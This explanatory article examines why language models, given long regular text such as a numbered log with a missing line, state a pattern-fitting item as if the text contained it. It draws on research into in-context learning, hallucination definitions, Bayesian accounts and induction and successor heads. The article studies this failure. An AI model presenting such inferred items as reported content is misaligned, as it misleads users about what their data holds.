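# How regular patterns in a long context lead language models to fabricated continuations

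## What a fabricated continuation is

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, predict how a text continues. When the text is long and regular, they may produce a fabricated continuation, which is an item that fits the pattern but is not in the text or is not the right answer.

Suppose a log has entries numbered 1 to 400, with one reading per line. The first reading is 117, and each later reading is 4 higher than the one before. The line for entry 287 is missing. A user pastes the log into a chat window and asks for the reading of entry 287, and the model answers "1261".

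The arithmetic is correct if the n-th reading is 117 + 4(n − 1), which makes the 287th 1261. An honest answer could include the same number, with the explanation that the log has no entry 287 and that the reading would have been 1261 if the pattern held. A user who gets only the number will believe that the log contains this entry. The user may need to know that it is missing, because the instrument may have been off that day or somebody may have deleted a record.

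The failure can also occur when an entry is in the log but breaks the pattern. Suppose entry 150 is 702, but the pattern would make it 713. A model that answers 713 has overlooked an exception, whereas for entry 287 it made up a missing entry.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

Software cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. A typical vocabulary has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026). The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. In Barolo's example, it might give 8% to "participants" and 6% to "women" after "The study found that". A selection rule picks one token, the program adds it to the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text. The model learned to do this in pre-training, which used trillions of tokens of existing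 text to adjust its weights (its internal numerical settings) so that it gave a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Training does this by reducing the loss, a number that is higher when that probability is lower.

A model's context is everything it can read when it produces its next token, including the question, any pasted document, and its own output so far. The context window is the maximum length of the context. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, Barolo gives a window of 400,000 tokens, input and output combined. The log takes up only a few thousand tokens, so none of it has been cut off, and the line for entry 287 is absent from the log itself.

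In-context learning is picking up a task or a regularity from the context, with no change to the model's weights. In *Language Model Behavior*, Chang and Bergen (2023) use the term for prompts that include worked examples, such as a few English words with their French equivalents, followed by an English word for the model to translate. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue for a much wider definition, which covers any sequence whose earlier parts help to predict the later ones, including time series. The log fits only the wider definition, because nobody tells the model that the readings rise by 4 or gives it a task.

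*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) measures in-context learning as the fall in average loss from the 50th token of a context to the 500th. (Induction heads are model components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.) *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) argues that this ability follows predictably from next-token training, at least for sequences like those in the training data. If that is right, training a model this way produces one that extrapolates logs, even if its developers don't want it to.

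A model that has only been pre-trained is a base model, and all it does is continue text. Developers usually train it further on instructions paired with good responses and on people's preferences between responses, which produces an instruction-trained model. The distinction affects what we can call a failure. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, point out that a base model may follow a question with a wrong answer and then an explanation of why it is wrong, because textbooks do this. Scoring the wrong answer as an error assumes that the model was attempting a right one. They concede that the line between the two kinds of model is blurry, since developers often mix instruction data into pre-training. Still, when a base model is given text ending in "Entry 287:" and writes 1261, it has produced a likely continuation, and it is doubtful whether that counts as telling anyone anything,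 whereas an instruction-trained model's answer to a user's question clearly does.

### Two senses of hallucination

A model's unfounded statements are usually called hallucinations, a term with two senses that are easy to confuse. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term's history. Machine translation researchers used it for output unrelated to the source text. Summarization researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the document does not support, true or not. Later, when models began answering questions with no document attached, it came to cover false statements about the world.

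An answer can fit one of the two senses but not the other. In an example from the same paper, the context places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, but when asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. This reply is true about the world but unfaithful to the context.

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) propose reserving "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with what the model had access to. They call a hallucination intrinsic when it conflicts with the input or goes beyond what the input supports, and extrinsic when it is inconsistent with the training data. They treat false claims about the world as a separate problem, factuality.

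The answer "1261" is unfaithful to the context. We can't tell from the log whether it is also false about the world, because that depends on what the instrument did. Some other fabricated continuations are faithful to the context but false, such as when a prompt contains worked examples with wrong answers and the model continues in the same style. A definition of fabricated continuation therefore has to mention the task as well as the context.

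### Four conditions

A model's statement is a fabricated continuation when all of these hold:

1. The context holds a regularity, meaning a rule that lets a reader predict some items from the others.
2. The regularity predicts a particular item at the place in question, and this expected item is the one the model gives.
3. The context or the task does not support that item: the context neither contains nor implies it, or the task's true answer is different.
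4. The model states the item without marking it as inferred.

A fabricated continuation extends a real regularity, and a model's own description is a poor guide to whether the regularity is real. In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) showed five models, including OpenAI's o3, the first five terms of 724 integer series and asked for the rule in one sentence. All five models explained every arithmetic series correctly. When one term of such a series was off by 1, the average success rate fell to 41.7%. For random series it was 26.8%, although "these numbers are random" would have counted as a success. o3 also graded the answers, and the models date from the spring of 2025, so I wouldn't rely on the exact figures. Making up a rule for random numbers is a related failure, but it isn't a fabricated continuation because there was no pattern to continue.

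The word "support" also needs care, because a pattern can suggest a value without implying it. *Auto-Fill* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that predicts missing cells in spreadsheets, gives a table of county election results with one of Bill Clinton's percentages missing. The other columns for that county are 36.05, 28.66 and 1.10. Vote shares add up to 100, so a model can deduce from the table that the missing one is 34.19. It can't deduce the log's remaining reading in the same way. Instruments stick and skip, so the 399 orderly lines make 1261 likely but don't imply it. If the log had a header stating that the counter always advances by exactly 4, the reading would follow, and the model could fairly give it.

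### Hard cases

The table applies the conditions to six cases, with loops split in two because they come out differently.

| Case | Regularity in the context | Model gives the expected item | Item lacks support | Not marked as inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request to continue the sequence | Yes | Yes | No | No, the request marks it |
| Forecast labelled as one | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copying slip | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
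| Endless loop, repeating a true remark | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Endless loop, repeating digits | Yes | Yes | Only if the true digits do not repeat | Yes |
| Wrong sum that fits the pattern | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Missing value, guessed correctly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A model that answers 1717 when asked for entry 401 is not fabricating. The same is true for puzzles such as "Find the missing element in 5, 7, 1, 3, 6, 8, 4", which *Attention Overflow* (2024) uses as a test. The right answer is the expected item, 2, because the question asks for a guess. A model that simply continues a text, with no question to answer, is not fabricating either. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) includes a prompt that breaks off after "Part 1", which the model continued through "Part 9".

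A labelled forecast fails only the last condition. Liu, Gangal and colleagues insist that "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims and that an evaluator should not merge them. *Auto-Fill* keeps them separate by showing its predictions on suggestion cards, with a notice that they may be incorrect, and it abstains (offers no value) when its confidence is too low. However, the label has to apply to the claim that is uncertain. "The reading is about 1261" hedges the size of the number but still implies that entry 287 exists. Labels also get lost, because once a user accepts a suggestion, the cell may hold only a number, which the next model to read the table will treat as data.

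In a copying slip, the model gives a wrong item that the pattern did not predict. Entry 286 of the log reads 1257, as the pattern predicted, so a model that answers 1275 has made a copying slip.

Loops are harder to classify. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, count a response as looping when the same run of 30 units of text appears in it at least 20 times. They also report that a model grows more confident in continuing the repetition as it repeats. The model's own output is part of its context, so a loop does give it a regular pattern to continue. But in one of their traces, a small model working on a problem about two-letter words gets stuck restating that each word is a sorted pair of letters. The repeated statement is useless but true, so the model hasn't fabricated anything.

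*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 700 tasks that tend to provoke loops, including square roots and long division, and found repeating digits in every model. The rate ranged from 4.4% of tasks for Claude Opus 4.1 with its reasoning mode on to 29.9% for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. A repeating block can be correct in long division of whole numbers, but the square root of 2 is irrational, so its digits never settle into a cycle. A model that presents such a cycle as the true expansion meets all four conditions for a fabricated continuation. The published rates count repetition whether or not it is correct, so they don't measure how often models fabricate continuations.

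A wrong sum could appear on a worksheet that lists 60 + 57 = 117, 70 + 51 = 121 and 80 + 45 = 125, followed by 90 + 41. The correct answer is 131, but the earlier answers rise by 4 each time, and the model continues that pattern by writing 129. This meets the definition of a fabricated continuation even if the model made an addition error that happened to give 129. The definition's conditions apply only to the answer because one answer rarely reveals its cause. To find the cause, an experimenter has to give the model the same sum without the earlier lines and see whether the error goes away.

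Similarly, a correct answer may not show whether the model inferred it or copied a pattern. Chan and colleagues gave 13 base models premises such as "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch." and had them complete the argument. They then replaced the second premise with "Sam made dinner", so that "Ann had lunch" does not follow from the premises. Across 7,600 prompts of each kind, most of the models nearly always produced the clause that simple copying would predict, whether or not it was a valid conclusion.

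A continuation can be fabricated even if it happens to be correct. Suppose a paper backup turns up and shows that entry 287 did read 1261. The model's number was right, but the model still reported a line that the log does not have. Bang and colleagues give a similar example, in which a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and a model answers "Paris" when asked what location the document gives. They class the answer as both factual and hallucinated. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024) likewise counts as hallucination any output that a reader cannot verify from the given context.

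Liu, Gangal and colleagues sort claims into true, false and unknown, and count only false ones as hallucinations, so the result depends on which claim is judged. Judged against the log alone, "the instrument read 1261" is unknown and so not a hallucination, but "the log gives 1261 for entry 287" is false and so is one. I think the second is the fair reading when a user has pasted in a log and asked what it contains, but a more loosely phrased question could be read either way.

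A benchmark that compares answers only with the true reading would therefore mark 1261 as correct and miss the failure, so scoring also has to account for which lines the model was shown. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar sample sequence, also starting 117, 121, 125, but it gives the model both the full sequence and the shortened copy and asks which items are missing. A model that names the missing numbers has fabricated nothing, because it can read them in the full sequence.

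## Why regular text makes the next item probable

A model can predict a text better once it has worked out what kind of text it is. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) based an account of in-context learning on this idea in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They suppose that every training document has a hidden concept, which determines what tends to come next. In Wikipedia biographies, for example, a name tends to lead to a nationality and then to an occupation. No document states its concept, so a model has to infer it from the words so far, and it does the same with a prompt. When GPT-3 is given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", it gives the highest probability to "Polish". Biographies don't contain lists like this, but a few names followed by nationalities are enough to identify the concept.

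If the model has learned its training text perfectly, its prediction is an average over all the concepts, and each concept counts in proportion to its probability given the context. Bayes' rule supplies those probabilities. For two competing hypotheses about a text, it takes this form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of item 1 × … × likelihood ratio of item n

The prior odds are the odds before the model has read any items. An item's likelihood ratio is its probability under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

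### A worked example

Suppose the log either follows a strict rule, with every reading 4 higher than the one before, or is varied text that produces the reading the rule predicts one time in ten. Strict rules are rare in ordinary text, so this one starts at odds of 1 to 1,000. Each reading that fits multiplies the odds by 10, because it has a probability of 1 under the rule and 0.1 under varied text.

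| Fitting items so far | Odds of rule against varied text | Probability of the rule | Probability that the next item is the expected one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| 1 | 1 to 100 | 0.010 | 0.109 |
| 2 | 1 to 10 | 0.091 | 0.182 |
| 3 | Even | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| 4 | 10 to 1 | 0.909 | 0.918 |
| 5 | 100 to 1 | 0.990 | 0.991 |
| 6 | 1,000 to 1 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The last column is the probability of the rule plus a tenth of the remaining probability, because varied text sometimes produces the expected item too. Most of the change comes between the second and fourth items. The starting odds are invented, but even a rule that started at 1 to a million would need only three more items to reach the same point.

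An exception eliminates the strict rule, which gave it a probability of zero. A looser rule, which 99 readings in 100 obey, remains possible. If entry 150 reads 702 instead of 713, the looser rule's odds fall by a factor of about 90 (0.9 divided by 0.01), and the next two fitting lines restore them. From then on, the looser rule gives the expected item a probability of about 0.99. One irregular line in a long log therefore barely changes the prediction for the lines after it.

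### Tests of the account

Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, ran an experiment similar to the worked example. They told OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models that a sequence of coin flips might come from a fair coin or from some non-random algorithm, then showed them a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails. Only 3 of the 64 possible six-flip continuations fit such a pattern. After a short context, the models' continuations looked random. After a longer one, a GPT-3.5 model put nearly all its probability on continuations that fitted the pattern. The switch was sudden, which Bigelow and colleagues take as a sign that the model settles on one hypothesis instead of averaging over several. In the worked example, a model that did this would jump from a probability of 0.1 to 1 as soon as the odds passed even.

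Their framework also suggests where prior odds come from. A rule that a short computer program can generate gets a higher prior than one that needs a long program, and "add 4 each time" needs only a very short one. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found a similar preference for simplicity in small transformers (the type of network behind most language models), which they trained from scratch on simple tasks. In one task, the network had to estimate the mix of balls in an urn from the balls drawn so far. Some networks behaved as if only the urns from their training existed, and others as if any urn were possible. A formula for the posterior odds of these two strategies, with three fitted numbers and a penalty for complexity, predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly. However, these odds shift during training, not as the network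 reads a context. This supports the idea that training favours simple strategies, but it doesn't test the sums in the table.

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) applied the odds formula to a context. They gave instruction-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters up to 128 yes-or-no questions, all answered in a way the models rarely would on their own. As the number of questions grew, the probability that Llama-3.1-8B would answer the next one the same way rose along an S-shaped curve, as in the table. Adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations moved the curve left or right, as a change in the prior odds would. With four fitted numbers, their formula predicted held-out averages with a correlation of 0.98.

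Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) ran the test most like the log in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B bare lists of number pairs in which the second number depended on the first through a noisy linear rule, much as a reading depends on its entry number. They compared the model's probabilities for the next digit with those from an exact Bayesian calculation. The correlation between the two expected values was 0.935 after 25 pairs and 0.988 after 100.

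### Likely text and true reports

The 0.999 in the table is the probability that a certain piece of text comes next, but a user who asks for entry 287 wants to know what the log contains. The orderly lines are no evidence about that, because anyone who reads the whole log can see that entry 287 isn't there.

A predictor is well calibrated if events it gives a 95% probability happen 95% of the time. Imagine 100 training documents in which a log with no line for entry 287 is followed by the words "Entry 287:". In 95 of them the next number is the expected one, perhaps because the document is a textbook exercise or because a clerk filled the gap from the pattern. A model that gives the expected number a 95% probability is calibrated for these documents, and training would penalize it for giving less. But a user who takes the number as the log's reading for entry 287 is wrong in every case, because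 the log has no such reading. Better calibration can't remove this error, much as Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model must sometimes state false facts about the world.

The proof by Xie and colleagues also concerns likely text. It shows that with enough examples, the model's error rate falls to the lowest possible level, provided that the concept behind the examples is distinct enough from the others. The proof defines the correct answer as whatever that concept would produce next, so an expected item would count as correct even if it were fabricated.

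The two questions often have the same answer. When someone asks about a line that is in the log, the most likely reply is a copy of that line, so an ideal text predictor would give 702 for entry 150. The Bayesian account therefore doesn't explain why a model would answer 713. To give that answer, the model must either miss the line or give it too little weight.

Instruction training is meant to bring the likely text closer to the true report. In Bayesian terms, it should raise the prior odds that the text is an assistant's careful answer rather than the next line of a log. This works only if the people who judge the model's responses during training check them against the log. A judge who doesn't check may well prefer a confident "1261" that fits the lines around it.

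Evidence in the context can also outweigh a changed prior. In the 2025 experiments by Bigelow and colleagues, enough examples brought back answers that later training had suppressed. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) compared examples with plain statements. Stating in the prompt how often a coin landed on heads had little effect on base models, which still gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80%. Instruction-trained versions did better, mainly when the stated figure was 0% or 100%. Showing Llama-3.1-8B as few as three flips brought its predictions much closer to the true odds. Neither study tested questions about a missing item, so they show that examples can outweigh training and instructions, but not how often this produces a fabricated continuation.

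### Sensitivity to order and format

Unlike real models, an ideal Bayesian predictor gives the same answer whatever the order of the examples, as long as the order carries no information. When Xie and colleagues gave a small transformer the same four examples in all 24 possible orders, its accuracy varied by 10 to 40%. This objection partly applies to the log. Because its lines are numbered, they would still determine the reading for entry 287 if shuffled, but a model that relies on the previous line would lose the pattern.

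In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested whether models predict as a Bayesian would by showing them 50 coin flips and having them generate more. The generated flips contain no new information about the coin, so a Bayesian predictor's forecasts should not drift on average as it adds them. Most models passed when generating 25 flips, though GPT-4 often didn't, and failures became more common with 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every reported model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Falck, Wang and Holmes conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, likewise report that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs in context.

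Chlon and colleagues accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian inference, but they ask how much the violations worsen predictions. After 256 symbols from a random source, two Qwen2.5 models were 0.011 to 0.039 bits per symbol worse than the exact calculation, once the researchers had mixed in a 1% uniform guess. On a geometric average, the models gave the symbol that came next about 1 to 3% less probability than the exact calculation did. This gap is far too small to matter for the log, where the expected item only has to be more probable than the alternatives.

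Other tests show larger errors. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven open models 100 flips of a biased coin, either one per conversation turn or all in one prompt. The format alone visibly changed the smaller models' predictions. Nearly all the models' predictions moved in the right direction, but those of small models tended to move too little, and those of larger models often moved too far, towards certainty that the next flip would be heads or tails. Such an overshoot would make a fabricated continuation more likely than the Bayesian calculation suggests.

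Given these results, the account still holds as a rough description of how predictions change, but not as an exact law or a description of what happens inside the model. Its scope is also limited. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that Xie and colleagues' result is not a theorem about arbitrary prompts in natural language.

### Items that are not independent

Multiplying likelihood ratios treats every line as independent evidence. The log has 399 readings, and if the first two set the start and the step, the other 397 would raise the odds to 10^394 to 1. Those odds are not credible, because the lines are not independent. Even in varied text, once the value has risen by 4 fifty times in a row, the chance of a fifty-first such rise is more than one in ten, since whatever caused the earlier rises will probably cause the next one too.

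Models also discount repeated evidence. In the 2025 experiments by Bigelow and colleagues, the logarithm of the odds grew as the number of examples raised to a power below 1. If, for illustration, it grew with the square root, the rule in the worked example would need 9 fitting items instead of 3 to reach even odds, and 36 instead of 6 to reach 1,000 to 1. The log in that example would still bring the odds to about 10^17 to 1. A discount of this size delays the point at which the expected item becomes the most probable, but a long log still reaches it.

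### Longer contexts

A stronger kind of discount limits the total weight of the evidence. Gupta and colleagues simulated a coin that switched from 75% heads to 25% halfway through 100 flips, and fitted a factor that multiplied the weight of each older flip at every step. For Llama-3.1-8B the factor was 0.88, so all earlier flips together never weigh more than about 8 fresh ones. For its instruction-trained version it was 0.47, which limits the total to about 2 fresh flips. In the worked example, with the prior left at full weight, a limit of 8 still allows a probability of 0.999, but a limit of 2 would keep the odds at 1 to 10 however long the log was. Forgetting is sensible when a coin changes, though, and the same model might forget less in a steady log. Instruction training also doesn't always make a model forget faster, since the factor for Mistral-7B rose from 0.69 to 0.91.

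Falck and colleagues found that as Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 received more data, their uncertainty shrank more slowly than a Bayesian model's would. Some of the small transformers that Xie and colleagues trained did worse with a few examples than with none, apparently because the prompt's unfamiliar layout interfered, but their accuracy recovered with more examples. In LEAPS, a test with much longer inputs, models often learned patterns less well as the inputs grew. The Bayesian account therefore gives good reason to expect that a few dozen regular lines will make the next one highly probable, but not that 400 lines will have a stronger effect than 100.

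## How attention heads copy and extend a sequence

The odds formula describes which item a model comes to predict, but not how the network computes that prediction. Researchers have worked out parts of the computation by studying the internals of models, mostly small ones. The part they understand best is the induction circuit, which repeats a sequence already in the context. In its simplest form, it consists of two attention heads, components that move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one.

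### Queries, keys and values

A transformer turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and a feed-forward block, and each of these adds to the vector. A head can bring in information from earlier positions, while a feed-forward block works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities.

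At each position, a head computes three shorter vectors. The query determines which positions the head will draw on. The key determines which queries this position will match. The value is the content that the head passes on if there is a match. To measure how well the current query q matches the key k at position j, the head multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, written q · k(j). It then turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

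weight on position j = exp(q · k(j)) ÷ the sum of exp(q · k(i)) over all positions i so far

(Real models also scale the products by a constant.) The head outputs the average of the values, using these weights. Because of the exponential, a key that matches clearly better than the others gets nearly all the weight, so the head in effect copies from one position. Researchers say the head "attends" to that position.

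### The circuit on "a b c a b"

Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, trace the circuit on the sequence "a b c a b", which should continue with c. The first of the two heads is a previous-token head. Its matching depends only on position, so at every token it attends to the token just before. It adds that token's identity to the current vector, as a kind of mark:

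| Position | Token | Mark from the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | None |
| 2 | b | Comes after a |
| 3 | c | Comes after b |
| 4 | a | Comes after c |
| 5 | b | Comes after a |

The induction head sits in a later layer. At position 5 the current token is b, so the head's query matches keys marked "comes after b". Only position 3 has that mark. The head attends to position 3, where the token is c, and copies c into the vector at position 5. This raises the score of c as the next token.

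The circuit needs two layers because the induction head can only match information that an earlier layer has written. It doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so it works on names, code and digits. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* describes signs of a second version in GPT-2. In this version, the earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the token after that copy.

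The same circuit can help a model answer correctly. If a user asks about entry 150 of the log, an induction head can match "150" in the question with "150" in the log and copy what follows, which is the correct reading, 702. It can't do this for entry 287 because the log has no such entry.

### Finding the heads in a real model

To find induction heads, researchers feed the model random tokens and then repeat them. Fittschen and colleagues use 16 sequences of 128 tokens, each repeated once. A head's prefix-matching score is its average attention weight from each token in the repeat to the token that followed the same token the first time. A perfect induction head would score 1. Chance is 1/128, or about 0.008, and an untrained model scores about 0.006. Fittschen and colleagues count a head as an induction head if it scores above 0.3. Because the tokens are random, familiar phrases from training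 cannot raise the score.

In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) tested eight small open models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families and found high scores in all of them. The best head in each model scored between 0.869 and 0.978.

The prefix-matching score measures only where a head attends. The definition of an induction head in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* also requires copying, which means raising the probability of the token the head attends to. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that helps translate between English, French and German scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying, probably because later layers still have to process its output.

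Another head in that model matched kinds of token instead of exact tokens. The researchers gave the model lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number stood for a combination of categories (0 for a month and an animal, 3 for a colour and a fruit). At the colon, the head placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the right combination, even though the words differed. Such loose matching matters for logs, because their lines resemble one another but never repeat exactly.

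### Do these heads drive in-context learning?

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, a paper by Anthropic researchers, first made the case that induction heads drive in-context learning. It examined 34 models, many of them at dozens of points during training. In models with at least two layers, in-context learning appeared abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads formed in the same window. Before that window, the loss at the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats below the loss at the 50th (a nat is a unit of loss based on natural logarithms). Afterwards the gap stayed at about 0.4 nats, so the model gave the later token about 1.5 times as much probability on a geometric average. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, did not acquire in-context learning.

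The researchers then changed the architecture so that a key could include information about the previous token. This lets a single layer do what otherwise takes two. With the change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before.

A passage from *Harry Potter* mentions "Mrs Dursley" twice before it first mentions "Mrs Potter". After induction heads had formed, the model was better at predicting names that recurred, but worse at predicting "Potter", because it now expected "Dursley" after "Mrs". The model was only continuing a text, so it fabricated nothing, but a similar shift in probability could produce a fabricated continuation.

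Timing alone can't establish the cause. Perhaps models learn at this point to combine heads across layers in many ways, and induction heads are only one result. Researchers test whether a component matters by ablation, which means switching it off and measuring how much worse the model's output gets. They may replace the component's output with zero, its average, or its output on a different prompt.

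In small models with attention heads but no feed-forward blocks, ablation showed that almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models with feed-forward blocks, ablation showed that these heads contribute, but it is less certain that they account for most of the learning. The researchers did not ablate heads in their large models, so their evidence there was limited to the timing, some examples of what individual heads do, and the resemblance to small models.

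### Ablations since then

In each of the eight small models, Saldaña Ulloa set the output of the highest-scoring induction head to zero, measured the drop in performance on a copying task, and compared it with the drop from removing each of 24 random heads. The drop was 9.6 standard deviations above the average for random heads in OPT-125M, 4.3 in Pythia-160M, and 2.1 in Pythia-410M. In the GPT-2 family, the effect was weak or indistinguishable from chance. Removing the feed-forward block in the same layer reduced performance about as much as removing the head, or more. In Pythia-70M, the score fell by 2.16 without the block and by 1.41 without the head.

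Induction heads can be important to a model even if removing one has little effect, because others may do the same job. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer model to read two labelled images and then label a third. The model was right 99.99% of the time, and several heads in its second layer became induction heads. Without the strongest one, it was still right about 98% of the time, and removing any other single head made almost no difference. Accuracy was also about 98% when the researchers switched off everything in that layer except the strongest head. Singh and colleagues warn that removing components one at a time can make an important one look useless.

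The damage from removing a feed-forward block is also hard to interpret. Fittschen and colleagues studied a 12-layer model of 127 million parameters, in which both heads of the circuit rely on a constant signal from the first feed-forward block. Setting the block's output to zero cut the main induction head's prefix-matching score from 0.70 to 0.03, but the score was 0.80 when they replaced the output with its average, which keeps only the constant. This suggests that the circuit needed the block's constant signal, but that the block wasn't doing the matching. Saldaña Ulloa removed blocks from the induction head's own layer, so this explanation may not apply there.

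Installing a circuit is a stronger test than removing one. Fittschen and colleagues trained a model on 100 million words of English, then reset its vocabulary and trained it on 30 million words of new text. It predicted held-out text much better than a model that started from random weights. They also copied only the first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads into a random model before the second round of training. This recovered 79% of the advantage, compared with 37% for the first layer and six random heads. A version written by hand, with no trained weights, recovered all of it.

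The advantage shrank once the randomly initialized model had formed its own induction heads. Together, these experiments leave little doubt that the circuit causes models to continue repeated text. The evidence is weaker for large models, where many heads and feed-forward blocks may also contribute.

### Items that never appeared

Literal copying can't explain the answer "1261" for entry 287, since 1261 appears nowhere in the log. Copying smaller tokens wouldn't produce it either, because every reading that begins with 126 has 5 or 9 as its next digit. A loosely matching induction head might copy the reading from a neighbouring line, but that would give 1257 or 1265, so the model has to compute 1261 rather than copy it.

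The simplest known mechanism is the successor head, an attention head that maps an item to the next one in a familiar order. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found such heads by passing a single token, such as "Monday", through the model's first feed-forward block and then through one attention head, with no surrounding text. They then checked which day scored highest. They tested eight kinds of sequence, including days, months, letters and the numbers from 1 to 200, and counted a head as a successor head if the correct next item scored highest for more than half of the tokens.

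Gould and colleagues found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters, though not in every model. The best successor head in Pythia-1.4B relied partly on features that represent the last digit of an item's position. For example, the model's vectors for "2", "32", "172" and "February" all contain the feature for 2. When the researchers subtracted the feature for 5 from the vector for "fifth" and added the feature for 7, the head favoured "eighth". This method worked for many other items but failed for days and letters.

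The successor head also matters in ordinary text. Gould and colleagues collected 64 passages with numbered items, such as footnotes and lists, that ended just before the next number. In all 64, removing the successor head's direct contribution lowered the correct number's score more than removing any other head's contribution did.

In the log, a successor head could therefore raise the probability of "287" after "286". If a user asked a model to copy out the log, this would push the model towards adding a line for the missing entry. The head learned the order of the numbers in training, so it doesn't need to learn it from the log. But it moves one step at a time through sequences of single tokens, so it may not account for how a model continues the readings, which rise by 4.

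### Circuits in other models

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested whether the same kinds of head continue sequences in three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Each model correctly continued 76 to 81% of 118 short sequences of days, months, ordinals and numbers. For each model, Xu removed the five heads whose attention most resembled that of a successor head.

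The results differed widely between models. In Pythia 1B, accuracy fell by 38 percentage points. In OLMo 1B, it fell by 81 points, to about zero, but removing five random heads from the same layer lowered accuracy by 58 points on average, so a large part of the drop was not specific to the heads being tested. In OLMoE 1B-7B, accuracy fell by only 2 points, whereas removing the model's previous-token heads lowered it by 58.

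Xu concludes that a head's attention pattern doesn't prove that the head causes the behaviour. This is only a limited problem for Gould and colleagues' findings, because they selected heads by their output rather than by where they attend. But it does mean that a circuit found in one model may be a poor guide to other models.

Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, looked for the whole circuit around such heads. They gave GPT-2 Small texts in which a sequence was spread over several sentences, such as "Kyle was born in February. Bob was born in March." They used numerals, number words and months, and removed components one by one to see which the model needed. The three kinds of sequence shared a set of important components:

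- An attention head in an early layer links neighbouring members of a sequence. When a prompt mixed months in order with numbers out of order, the head linked the months but not the numbers.
- A head in a middle layer carries this information to the last token, with more weight on the recent members.
- A successor head in a later layer attends to the latest member. Removing it from the circuit reduced performance by 28 to 43%, depending on the kind of sequence.
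- The feed-forward block in the same layer as the successor head appears to do most of the work of finding the next item. Removing it reduced performance by more than 90%, and in most texts the correct item became the model's leading prediction only after this block.

The early head responds to the order of a list, which could help explain why an orderly list has a stronger effect than a jumbled one.

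Lan and colleagues found similar heads in Llama-2-7B and tested them on larger steps, which brings the experiment closer to the log. They ablated the attention heads of each circuit and asked the model to continue sequences that rose by 2, 3, 10 or 100. The model failed on 96 to 100% of prompts, compared with 4 to 28% when they ablated random heads. They didn't test steps of 4, but there is no obvious reason those would differ.

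However, the same ablations broke 92 to 100% of two-digit additions and subtractions. Lan and colleagues take this as evidence that sequences and arithmetic share circuits. Each full circuit had 80 to 100 components, so the result could also mean that removing so many heads damages the model's handling of numbers in general.

### Inferring a rule from examples

A model that extends the log also has to work out from the text that the step is 4. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied how models pick up an unfamiliar rule of this kind. They used off-by-one addition, in which every answer is one too high. Given 1+1=3, 2+2=5 and 3+3=?, a model that follows the examples answers 7 instead of the ordinary sum, 6.

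All six models tested learned the rule to some extent, and more examples always helped. Llama-3 (8B) and Phi-4 (14B) were nearly perfect after eight examples. The researchers excluded questions whose answer had appeared in an earlier example, so the models couldn't succeed by copying.

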